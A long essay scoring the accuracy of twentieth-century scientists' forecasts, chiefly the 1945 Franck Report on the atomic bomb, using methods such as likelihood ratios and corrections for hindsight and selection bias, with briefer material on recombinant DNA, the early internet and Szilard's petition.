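# How well scientists foresaw the long-term consequences of their technologies

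## The three projects and how to judge foresight

Scientists who invent a powerful technology often predict its consequences in memos, letters and committee reports. Three groups in the twentieth century left records detailed enough to check: the physicists and chemists who built the atomic bomb, the biologists who first joined DNA from different organisms, and the engineers who designed the internet. Enough time has passed to compare their predictions with what happened. The comparison is difficult, partly because anyone making it already knows the outcome.

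### The bomb, recombinant DNA and the internet

The bomb project grew out of Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's discovery, in Berlin in December 1938, that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus. The United States began a full-scale programme in 1942 under an army engineer, Brigadier General Leslie Groves. It had 130,000 workers at its peak and had cost $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), a history for the US Department of Energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons, and the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago did much of the research on plutonium. The first test, Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

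By that spring the open questions were political: whether the United States should use the bomb on a city without warning, what it should tell the Soviet Union, and whether it should seek international control of atomic energy after the war. In early May, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up an Interim Committee of senior officials to advise on these questions, with Oppenheimer and three other physicists as its Scientific Panel. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* describes how scientists at the Met Lab, unhappy with what they heard of the committee's conclusions, decided to write a second opinion. The chemist and physicist James Franck chaired the group of seven that wrote it, *The Franck Report* (1945), by Franck, Hughes and colleagues, dated 11 June. One of the seven, the physicist Leo Szilard, went further on 17 July with *A Petition to the President of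 the United States* (1945), which 69 others at the laboratory also signed.

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms and copying the result in a host cell, usually a bacterium. In the summer of 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg lectured in Sicily on joining DNA from a bacterial virus to DNA from a monkey tumour virus, and his listeners argued about the hazards until midnight (*Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, 2025). Three years later Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), a group of eleven scientists, published an open letter in *Science* asking researchers to hold off from two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), these were putting resistance genes into bacterial species that lack that resistance, and linking animal virus genes to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves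 inside bacteria. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to settle which experiments could go ahead and under what containment. They refined the ban and lifted part of it, according to *Trust in Science*, a paper comparing the episode with later debates on gene editing.

The internet had no such moment of decision. It began as the ARPANET, a network funded by the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. The ARPANET carried its first message in October 1969 and used packet switching, which sends data as small, separately addressed blocks. Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain had each worked out the idea during the 1960s. In 1974 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published a method for joining separate networks into one, and on 1 January 1983 the ARPANET switched to protocols that grew out of that method. The designers repeatedly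 had to decide which jobs the network should do and which it should leave to the computers attached to it. The main documents are J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor's 1968 essay *The Computer as a Communication Device*, Cerf and Kahn's 1974 paper, and David Clark's 1988 account of the design philosophy behind the protocols. Some of the forecasts are in the designs, because an engineer who builds a limit into a system is in effect predicting that demand will stay below it.

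### Scoring an old statement

A small psychology study shows what scoring a prediction involves. Just before President Nixon's visit to China in February 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of fifteen possible results of the trip (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974). One was that Nixon would meet Mao at least once. This is a good claim to score because it has a date and a plain test, and Nixon did meet Mao. Another was that the United States would set up a permanent diplomatic mission in Peking without granting recognition. Nixon flew home without one, but the United States opened a liaison office there in 1973 and granted full recognition only in 1979. The claim therefore fails if the deadline is the end of the visit, but more or less succeeds if the deadline is two years later. A third was that Nixon would announce that the trip had been a success.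 A careless scorer could easily check whether the trip succeeded instead of whether Nixon said it had.

Scoring therefore starts with a checkable claim, worded as closely to the original as possible. Before looking up the outcome, the scorer sets a date and a measure, using the forecaster's own where the text gives them. Establishing the outcome can also take some work. Fischhoff and Beyth's students often disagreed with one another, and with the press, about which of the events had happened.

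The claim then gets one of four verdicts. It is borne out if what it describes happened by the date and on the measure. It is partly borne out if only some of it happened, or if it happened late or on a smaller scale. It is not borne out if the date passed and it had not happened. It cannot be scored if it is too vague to test, if it depended on a condition that never came about, or if the evidence is missing. The last step is to list the omissions, which are important consequences that the forecasters did not mention. Without that list, a group could score perfectly by forecasting only what was obvious.

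All this applies to forecasts, which say that something will happen. A warning says only that some harm could happen, so it may be sound even if the harm never comes. For example, as the Trinity test approached, the planners realised that fallout over nearby towns was a real hazard, so army agents mapped everyone within forty miles and the planners drew up evacuation plans. Afterwards the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, reported that no house his teams had checked received a dangerous amount, but that the dust had been a potentially very dangerous hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and almost 90 miles long. It would be silly to mark the planners down for the lack of casualties. Their real failure was that the army's survey missed several ranch families, who went on to receive significant exposures.

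A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will follow if somebody does, or fails to do, a particular thing. Franck's committee made several. It expected an arms race if the nations reached no agreement on control. They reached none, so that forecast can be tested. The committee also thought that showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island would create the best atmosphere for an agreement. The United States never held the demonstration, so this claim cannot be scored, however plausible it seems.

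Some forecasts fail because people believed them. If biologists say that an experiment might create a dangerous microbe, and everyone stops doing the experiment, the microbe's absence is no evidence that the biologists were wrong. The 1974 letter had this effect for a time, when researchers everywhere kept to the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. A self-defeating forecast is best read as a claim about what will happen if nobody acts. Once people act, the outcome alone cannot show whether the forecast was right, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere, for instance from people who later ran the feared experiment under safe conditions. Anyone whose forecast failed can claim that it worked as a warning, so this defence should count only where the record shows that people took a particular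 step because of the forecast, and that the step could have prevented the harm.

### How little one outcome can tell

Many of the statements that matter most concern disasters that their authors thought unlikely, and here the outcome is a poor judge. Suppose that two people assess the same danger. One puts the chance of disaster at 5% and the other at 0.1%, and nothing happens. On the first person's estimate the chance of this quiet outcome was 0.95, and on the second's it was 0.999. The likelihood ratio, which measures how far the outcome favours one estimate over the other, is

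0.999 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05.

A reader who began with even odds on which of the two people was the better judge should now favour the second by only about 51 to 49, although their estimates differ by a factor of fifty. Had the disaster happened, the ratio would have been 0.05 / 0.001, or 50 to 1 in favour of the first person. It would take about 60 independent trials in a row without a disaster to reach odds of even 20 to 1 for the second. Trials are often not independent, because the same unknown fact about physics or biology affects all of them.

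Before the Trinity bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos discussed whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the earth. Fehner and Gosling report that they dismissed the possibility as extremely remote. The atmosphere did not ignite, but a colleague who had put the risk at one in twenty would also have expected that result, so the credit the scientists deserve depends on the physics behind their judgement.

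Probabilities can be tested properly when there are many of them. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen, and likewise at every other level. Fischhoff and Beyth analyzed about 1,900 predictions and found their students generally well calibrated, except about events they thought nearly impossible. As far as the students could later tell, 10% of the events they had given no chance happened, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. The scientists of 1945 and 1974 seldom attached numbers to their fears, and none left close to 1,900 forecasts.

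### Hindsight bias

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence that came before it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of a field that had by then produced more than 800 papers, describes it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before the event. The founding experiments date from 1975 and are short enough to follow in full in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper.

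In the first experiment, each student read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar episode, such as the British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, which was false for three of the groups. In one run, students who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False endings also raised the estimates. Students gave a stalemate followed by a peace settlement a 12.3% chance when they weren't told the result, and 27.0% when told it had happened. The probability was higher in all 24 such comparisons across the episodes, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also affected which evidence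 students considered relevant. Those who had read of a British victory found it highly relevant that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who had read of a Gurkha victory thought it hardly mattered.

Some of this may be reasonable, since anyone who learns that a side won can infer that it was stronger than it looked. The other two experiments tested whether people could set that knowledge aside. In the second, 80 students read the endings and had to answer as if they didn't know them. They still rated the reported outcome as more likely than the uninformed students had, by 9.2 points on average. In the third, 94 students had to guess how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. This task is uncomfortably similar to that of historians, who also have to judge what other people could have known.

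The effect may be less reliable than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work. One, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a bias of 0.60 standard deviations in the second experiment. The other two failed, but they are so similar that they may be one project reported twice. The more recent of these, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12.

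The evidence on memory is more consistent, and it is more relevant to judging what scientists later said about themselves. Some time after Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow, Fischhoff and Beyth went back to their students without warning and asked them to recall the probabilities they had given. About three-quarters tended to remember giving higher figures than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was weak for events that had not happened. Newer studies have found similar errors. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people misremembered how confident they had been before a task, recalling a level closer to how well they had actually done. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), participants rated outcomes as less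 foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew them, the reverse of the classic result, but they still remembered their expectations as closer to what happened than they had been.

A scientist looking back after thirty years has had far longer than six months for this to happen. Berg's recollection of that night in Sicily is decent evidence that the conversation took place, but much weaker evidence of how likely anyone there thought an accident was. The 1974 letter is a better source for that because its signatories wrote it before they knew the answer. Documents can also be unreliable. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that Manhattan Project officials had cut and altered passages before the report came out in 1946, in one place changing "a million times more destructive" to a thousand times. A score based on the published text would therefore partly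 reflect the censors' changes.

### Which forecasts survive

Even when old documents are copied faithfully, people are more likely to remember the correct warnings than the mistaken ones, and this selection effect can make a whole profession look wiser than it was. Suppose 20 of 200 memos about the future turn out to be right. If later writers rediscover 90% of the right memos and 10% of the wrong ones, they will have 18 of each, and a success rate of 10% will look like 50%.

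The Franck Report may owe some of its fame to the parts that came true. Eugene Rabinowitch, who helped write it, also contributed to its survival by asking for its release in January 1946. The officer who passed on his request noted that most of the contents were already public, and supposed that the aim was to show that the scientists had seen the political problems before the bombs fell. Nobody could yet have chosen the report because it was right about Soviet weapons, since the first Soviet test was still three and a half years away. Later historians could, and they would have had less reason to reprint a paper that had forecast a lasting American monopoly.

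Selection bias can't be fully corrected, because nobody can count the memos that were thrown away. It helps to score every claim in a famous document, including the dull and embarrassing ones, and to compare the document with what well-placed colleagues were writing in the same weeks. For the Franck Report of June 1945, those colleagues were the four physicists of the Scientific Panel, who had the same secret information as Franck's committee and disagreed with it. A better check is a set of forecasts that somebody collected before the outcomes were known.

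## The Franck Report, forecast by forecast

Seven people at the Met Lab finished the Franck Report on 11 June 1945, as sixteen typed pages headed "Political and Social Problems". They wrote it for Stimson's Interim Committee and began by conceding that scientists did not "presume to speak authoritatively" about national policy. They then made more than a dozen forecasts about it, which were less consistently accurate than the report's reputation suggests.

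### Authors, readers and censors

James Franck, a refugee from Germany and a Nobel laureate in physics, was associate director of the laboratory's chemistry division. Glenn Seaborg had developed the first chemical process for extracting plutonium from irradiated uranium. The other members were Leo Szilard, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, J. C. Stearns and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report. Rabinowitch later wrote that the emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan came from Franck and Szilard. His remark appears above the archive's text of the report.

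Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2017), in *The Franck Report*. Arthur Compton, the Met Lab's director, attached a note complaining that the report ignored "the probable net saving of many lives". Compton also sat on the Scientific Panel, which rejected the report's advice on 16 June. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) shows from the Interim Committee's papers that on 21 June the committee again recommended using the bomb at the "earliest opportunity". Rabinowitch remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists. Stimson may never have seen the report, and Truman never heard of the demonstration option, according to the museum's *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?*.

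Stimson did get a summary. On 26 June his assistant George Harrison told him that the Chicago scientists opposed using the bomb against any enemy "at this time". Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, shows that this was wrong, and that Compton's covering note had made a similar mistake. Franck's committee had accepted that the United States could bomb Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved, and perhaps after an ultimatum. Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, suggests that the bombings might not have happened if the government had listened. That may be right, but the government could still have bombed a city while following all of the committee's advice.

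The public first read the report in May 1946, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, after army officials had given Rabinowitch a list of eight changes. Several had no technical content. The censors removed the sentence saying that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an agreement, and they softened a criticism of "military tacticians". They had also inked over one sentence in the original so heavily that Wellerstein could read it only in 2014, from a copy in the National Archives. It expressed the fear that other nations would come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is unsure he read "nascent" correctly.

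That list omits the differences that matter most for scoring. In June 1945 the committee expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", but in the published, edited text such bombs may exist "at present". The edited text also omits the committee's doubt that the first bombs would defeat Japan and its forecast of an American stockpile. A typical bomb of the mid-1950s destroys five square miles in the original summary and ten in the edited one. The area of the United States changes from six million square miles to three million, which is about right. Wellerstein noticed some of the unlisted changes but could not tell who had made them. The edits turned a forecast that had already failed into a statement of fact, so anyone who scores the published version will give the committee credit for it. The verdicts below are therefore based on the June 1945 text.

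### The scores

| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy protects the American lead for only "a few years" | Soviet test in August 1949 | Borne out |
| Nobody can monopolise uranium | The Soviet Union mined enough at home and in Eastern Europe | Borne out |
| Rivals need three or four years to overcome the head start | Four years and three weeks after Hiroshima | Borne out |
| Rivals need eight to ten years to draw even | By 1955, close in weapon design but far behind in numbers | Partly borne out |
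| Breeding gives the United States a substantial stockpile in five or six years | The stockpile came on time, without breeding | Partly borne out |
| Without international control, an arms race starts at once | Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima | Borne out |
| Science can promise no efficient defence | No defence can stop a large attack | Borne out |
| The race is likely to lead to war | No nuclear war by the end of 2026 | Not borne out |
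| Without control, only dispersing cities and industry can protect the country | It did neither, and nobody attacked it with nuclear weapons | Not borne out |
| Using the bomb costs support at home | Large majorities approved | Not borne out |
| Using the bomb costs support abroad | The evidence is too thin | Cannot be scored |
| The first bombs may not break Japan's resistance | Japan surrendered after two bombs and a Soviet attack | Cannot be scored |
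| Rationing uranium ore could control the bomb | Nobody tried it | Cannot be scored |
| "Denaturing" makes fissile material useless for bombs | It works for uranium but not for plutonium | Partly borne out |
| A 20,000-ton bomb arrives "ten years hence" | It arrived in five weeks | Not borne out |
| A demonstration creates the best atmosphere for agreement | Nobody held one | Cannot be scored |

The committee was most accurate about how quickly other countries could build a bomb. Its members reasoned that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940, that peace would scatter the project's own scientists across many colleges, and that the Soviet Union, with a sixth of the world's land (they wrote a fifth), was unlikely to lack uranium. The point about uranium deserves more credit than it usually gets, because Groves thought an American monopoly depended more on controlling the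 ores than on secrecy, and had tried hard to corner them.

The point about secrecy was less original, since senior officials had already reached the same conclusion. *Nuclear Time Capsule* (Vaynman, 2005) fairly calls the report "a prescient warning", but Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime research for the government, had written to Stimson in September 1944 about the limits of secrecy and the danger of an arms race. In a memorandum that he discussed with Truman on 25 April 1945, Stimson (1945) wrote that the United States would be alone for some years but almost certainly not indefinitely. Franck's committee was more specific than Stimson about the date, and officials later disagreed a good deal about when the Soviet bomb would come.

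"Draw even" is vague. On the most generous reading, it means having the same kinds of weapon, which the Soviet Union achieved when it tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three months after the forecast period ended. The Soviet Union still had only about 200 weapons that year, compared with some 2,400 for the United States, and didn't catch up in numbers until the late 1970s.

The Franck Report correctly forecast "a really substantial stockpile" in five or six years, but it was wrong about how the material would be made. In the first stage of production, the project separated the rare isotope uranium-235 or used it up in reactors to make a similar amount of plutonium. The committee thought a second stage, breeding, was about to begin and would supply the stockpile. Reactors would turn the common isotopes of uranium and thorium into fissile material, producing more than they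 consumed. The United States did have about 300 weapons in 1950 and more than 400 in 1951, but it got them by enlarging and improving the first-stage plants. Breeding never became an important source of American weapons material.

The Franck Report's forecast of war is hard to score because it gave no date or probability, referring only to "the war to which such an armaments race is likely to lead". Suppose "likely" meant 70%, and a sceptic at the time would have said 20%. The peaceful outcome then had a probability of 0.3 under the report's forecast and 0.8 under the sceptic's, which favours the sceptic by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. This is only moderate evidence against the forecast, which was sound as a warning, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a reason not to judge it too harshly.

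The Franck Report's worst forecasts were about public opinion. Recent polls had shown that Americans would disapprove of using poison gas even if it shortened the war with Japan. The committee inferred that they might feel the same way about an atomic bomb, and that its use might divide opinion at home. But Gallup found in August 1945 that 85% approved of the bombings. A business magazine's survey also found that over three-quarters approved, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of a Wikipedia article and therefore a weak source. The Franck Report also said "one can be certain" that the public would support every attempt to make the use of such weapons impossible. This was one of its most confident predictions, and it is hard to reconcile with those polls.

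Opinion abroad is harder to judge. Allied governments did not break with the United States, and in 1949 several joined NATO, which relied on the American bomb, but these decisions are poor evidence of what the public felt.

The committee said only that it was "doubtful" the first bombs would be enough against Japan. This can't be settled, because the Soviet Union declared war on 8 August, two days after Hiroshima and a day before Nagasaki, and nobody knows what Japan would have done if the bombs had come alone. The emperor announced the surrender on 15 August. Yoshida and von Hippel (2016), in *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power*, lean towards the Soviet attack as the greater shock. They point out that both cities were at least 700 kilometres from Tokyo and army leaders played the bomb down, reportedly telling the cabinet that the Hiroshima explosion could have been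 conventional. In his broadcast, however, the emperor blamed "a new and most cruel bomb" and did not mention the Soviet Union.

The Franck Report proposed two main methods of control. One was to ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could separate isotopes on a large scale, though the committee admitted that this would also rule out nuclear power. The other set no limit on production but required "exact bookkeeping" of where all the uranium went, perhaps with denaturing as a further safeguard. Denaturing means diluting a fissile isotope with other isotopes of the same element, so that the mixture can fuel a reactor but can't explode. Isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a government would need an isotope separation plant to undo the mixing. The committee thought denaturing would take two or three years to develop, a qualification that is missing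 from the edited text.

The idea is sound for uranium, and modern limits on the enrichment of civilian fuel are based on it, but it fails for plutonium. The extra isotopes make a plutonium bomb harder to design but do not prevent one, as the United States confirmed in 1962 by exploding a device made from reactor-grade plutonium. The bookkeeping proposal has held up best, since international inspectors now keep accounts of nuclear material in most countries. Vaynman credits the committee with seeing that material was the main constraint on building bombs, and later history supports the committee's view.

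### The bomb of "ten years hence"

The technical forecast is the easiest to check because the authors gave their working. They imagined a bomb with 20 kg of active material, of which 6% would undergo fission before the explosion blew the rest apart:

20 kg × 0.06 = 1.2 kg.

Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, give the energy from the fission of plutonium as 18.2 kilotons of TNT per kilogram. The imagined bomb would therefore yield

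1.2 kg × 18.2 kt/kg ≈ 22 kt,

close to the 20,000 tons in the report. With a slightly lower figure of 17 kilotons per kilogram the answer is 20.4. The physics was fine.

Franck's committee was wrong about the date. The Trinity test produced roughly the yield it had forecast for 1955, only 35 days after it finished writing. The exact yield is uncertain, but the comparison holds for all three of the following figures. The official yield is 21 kilotons, and the first radiochemical estimate was about 18. Selby and colleagues, who measured the decay products of short-lived fission fragments in thirteen samples of the glass left by the explosion, now put it at 24.8, give or take 2.

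The committee also underestimated how efficient the bomb would be. Trinity had a core of about 6 kg of plutonium inside a heavy shell of natural uranium, which held the core together for a moment longer. In *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026) accept an earlier estimate that 14.5 of the 21 kilotons came from the core and the rest from fission in the shell. If all 6 kg had fissioned, the core would have released about 109 kilotons, so its efficiency was 14.5 / 109, or 13%, more than twice what the committee expected ten years later. From four pieces of the glass, Norman and colleagues themselves measured a lower core yield of 9.1 kilotons, with an uncertainty of half that, which gives an efficiency of 8%, still above the committee's figure.

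The government had better information. On 23 April, Groves had estimated in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the power of each bomb was 5,000 to 20,000 tons "now", and "ultimately, possibly as much as 100,000". The committee's forecast for 1955, 20,000 tons, was the top of Groves's range for the summer of 1945.

The Franck Report's estimate of damage was much better. It predicted that a 20-kiloton bomb would destroy "something like 3 square miles" of a city. The bombs devastated about 4.4 square miles of Hiroshima and 1.8 of Nagasaki, an average of 3.1.

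The Franck Report also forecast that within ten years a bomb weighing less than a ton would destroy over ten square miles. To compare this with real weapons, we need to estimate the yield it would require. The energy of a blast spreads through a volume, so the distance at which it reaches a given pressure grows as the cube root of the yield. The damaged area grows as the square of that distance, or as the yield to the power 2/3. If 20 kilotons destroys 3 square miles, destroying ten would take about 120 kilotons, and destroying the five square miles given in the original summary would take 43.

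In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, with a yield of 15 megatons, or 750 times 20 kilotons. The same rule gives

3 × 750^(2/3) ≈ 3 × 82.5 ≈ 250 square miles.

This is about 25 times the committee's figure, and it came a year before the forecast's target date. The rule probably understates the area that would burn, because the reach of fire grows faster than the reach of blast.

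The comparison is a little unfair, though. The 1954 device weighed more than ten tons, so it could have destroyed over 20 square miles per ton, about double what the committee expected. Bombs of the kind the report described also existed by then. The American Mark 7, in service from 1952, weighed under a ton and yielded up to about 60 kilotons, enough to destroy roughly six square miles. That meets the figure in the original summary but falls short of the ten square miles in the body of the report. The Franck Report was roughly right about how much an aircraft could destroy per ton of bombs it carried, but it did not foresee how much a single bomb could destroy.

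This mattered for the Franck Report's main practical proposal, which was to spread people and factories so thinly that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. The report calculated that an enemy with ten tons of atomic explosives could destroy at least that much. Two bombs like the one at Bikini would do the same. If the country had begun this upheaval in 1945, it would have been preparing for a weapon that was out of date within nine years.

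### What the committee left out

The Franck Report's strangest omission is the danger of radiation. It mentions radioactive materials several times, always as a benefit of peace, but never mentions fallout or the harm radiation could do to people under a bomb. Scientists already knew of the danger. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had warned the British government that a uranium bomb would produce substances emitting "very powerful and dangerous radiations", in a memorandum that appears in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020). On 11 May 1945, a month before the Franck Report, Oppenheimer wrote to Groves's deputy about the radiological dangers of an explosion and the precautions needed. Fallout from the 1954 test made Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and did more to turn world opinion against testing than any argument about cities.

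The Franck Report does not mention the hydrogen bomb by name either. Bush and Conant had raised the possibility of enormously powerful hydrogen bombs in their letter of September 1944, and the journalist William Laurence recalled in *The Hell Bomb* that he had heard of preliminary designs at Los Alamos in the spring of 1945. The report may allude to such a bomb when it calls the new weapon "a million times" more destructive than the German rocket bomb. Wellerstein suspects that the censor cut this to a thousand because it hinted at the hydrogen bomb. The V-2 rocket carried about a ton of explosive, so the Nagasaki bomb was some twenty thousand times as powerful, and a factor of a million would mean a megaton, which fits his suspicion. The phrase may also have been a figure of speech. Either way, the report's calculations do not include such a weapon, and its dispersal plan makes sense only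 without one.

The Franck Report mentions rockets but does not foresee one carrying a nuclear warhead. It predicts that an attacker would hide "infernal machines" in American cities beforehand, and it assumes that any American reply would have to come by aircraft. By July 1954 the General Advisory Committee (1954), the scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission, had "Possible Thermonuclear Missiles" on a meeting agenda. The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental missile in 1957.

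The Franck Report did not predict deterrence, though a quick reader could easily think it did. Early on, it raised the idea of building weapons so fast that nobody would dare attack "from fear of overwhelming retaliation", but rejected it. The report argued that American industry could certainly produce more and better bombs than any other country's, but that a larger stockpile would not prevent a surprise attack. An enemy who expected to be outnumbered would be more tempted to strike first, and by exploding hidden bombs in every major city at once, he could cripple the country before it retaliated. The retaliation would be weak, since it would depend on aircraft attacking a nation whose people and factories might be widely scattered.

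Much of this was good strategic reasoning. Forces that an enemy can destroy on the ground invite a first strike, and American strategists spent much of the 1950s worrying about this. But Franck's committee did not foresee that both sides would build forces that could survive an attack, above all missiles in submarines, which the United States began to send on patrol in 1960. After that, neither side could expect to make itself safe by striking first. The committee had told the government that it knew of no possibilities besides international control and dispersal, but survivable forces were a third. Whether they are the reason there has been no nuclear war is still in dispute.

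### Would a demonstration have helped?

People remember the Franck Report best for proposing a demonstration of the bomb on a desert or barren island, but the proposal takes up only a few paragraphs. Representatives of all the United Nations, which at the time meant the countries allied against the Axis, would have watched. The United States could then say that it had such a weapon, had not used it, and would give it up if others joined in supervising it. The demonstration was meant mainly to help bring about a treaty after the war, and only secondarily to frighten Japan into surrender.

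The Scientific Panel answered a different question. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Yoshida and von Hippel point out that this replaced the allied audience with a Japanese one. A night explosion over Tokyo Bay might well have failed to persuade Japanese officials, because few would have happened to be looking and nothing would have remained to inspect. The fireball would have reached its peak after about a second and a half and faded to a tenth of that by eight seconds. An explosion over forested mountains within 50 kilometres of the capital would at least have left a patch of burnt and flattened trees three kilometres across. None of this is an argument against a demonstration for allied diplomats, whom the Americans could have told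 where to look.

The panel replied briefly to the committee's main argument. It wrote that some of its colleagues believed using the bomb in the war would "improve the international prospects", and that it leaned toward this view itself. Compton had made a similar point in his covering note, arguing that unless the bomb was used in the war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect from another. So both groups wanted to prevent a nuclear war but disagreed about whether horror at the bomb would bring nations together or divide them.

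The committee was also less attached to a demonstration than later admirers have been, and recommended one only if the government was optimistic about international control. If the government thought the chances of control were slight, the Franck Report advised against even an early demonstration, because it would start the arms race sooner and the United States would do better to keep quiet and extend its lead. The committee qualified this advice too, because Congress might not pay for a weapon nobody had seen, and other governments might hear of the secret programme and grow suspicious.

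The reasons for pessimism were already strong. According to a history of the project by OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected any suggestion of telling the world about the bomb as a step towards an agreement when they met at Hyde Park in September 1944. The Soviet Union had also known about the project since 1942. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, knew this and concluded that openness was the only sensible policy, according to Fehner and Gosling. A sceptic could conclude instead that one well-staged demonstration of the bomb might not have repaired Stalin's trust, because he had known of the programme for three years while his allies hid it from him.

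The negotiations failed. In June 1946 the American delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once this system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic bombs and destroying the existing ones first, and he refused to give up the veto. In July, while the talks continued, the United States exploded two more bombs at Bikini. The UN commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

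The failure to reach an agreement does little to confirm the Franck Report's warning that a surprise attack "may easily destroy all our chances" of one, because the report's opponents expected failure too. Suppose that a supporter of a demonstration gave an agreement a 50% chance if the United States demonstrated the bomb first and 20% if it attacked without warning, while a sceptic who distrusted Stalin gave it 5% either way. After the surprise attack, the supporter would have put the chance of failure at 80% and the sceptic at 95%, so the failure if anything slightly favours the sceptic, by a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. They disagreed mainly about whether a demonstration would lead to an agreement, which can't be tested because the United States never held one.

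The content of the talks is a little more informative than their result. The delegates fought over the veto, inspection, and who should disarm first. These disputes came from a general mistrust between two rival powers, and all of them could plausibly have arisen after a demonstration on a barren island. But the committee had written that only "lack of mutual trust" could stand in the way of an agreement, and nobody can measure how much of the mistrust of 1946 came from Hiroshima. The polls don't help either, because they recorded Americans' approval of the bombings after both had taken place, when Japan was surrendering or had already surrendered. That approval is no guide to how Americans would have felt about a demonstration in July, with no end to the fighting in sight.

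Yoshida and von Hippel, who are sympathetic to the committee, ask whether a demonstration and an offer of international control would have helped to prevent the arms race, and answer "perhaps not", given Stalin's paranoia. They also suggest that the strong taboo against using nuclear weapons may owe something to what people saw in the two ruined cities, and that a demonstration in a desert might not have created it.

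## Szilard's petition, his other forecasts and his colleagues' views

Szilard signed the Franck Report in June 1945, but by July he had stopped hoping to win an argument about consequences. He thought the Interim Committee would consider only the bomb's immediate effect on the war, so the scientists could only oppose the bombing of cities on moral grounds and put their opposition on record. He explained this in interviews that his widow edited as *Reminiscences* (1968). His petition to President Truman is therefore a poor source of forecasts. He made plenty elsewhere, from 1933 onwards, and a good many were wrong.

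### The two petitions

Szilard finished the first version of his petition on 3 July. In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), 59 people asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". They called the bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and accused the American air forces of attacking Japanese cities by methods that Americans had condemned when the Germans used them on England.

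In a covering letter the next day, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard told colleagues that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He wrote that there were arguments of expediency on both sides, but that they needed a thorough analysis of the postwar world, which would not fit in a short petition. He reminded his readers that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting, even though Germans who protested risked their lives, a risk his readers did not face.

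The leading physicists and many of the biologists signed, but the chemists did not. They told Szilard that the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. Others said they would sign something milder, so he rewrote the petition. The final version, dated 17 July, leaves out the passages on ruthlessness and American bombing. Its signers asked only that Truman not use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and that, if Japan did refuse, he weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

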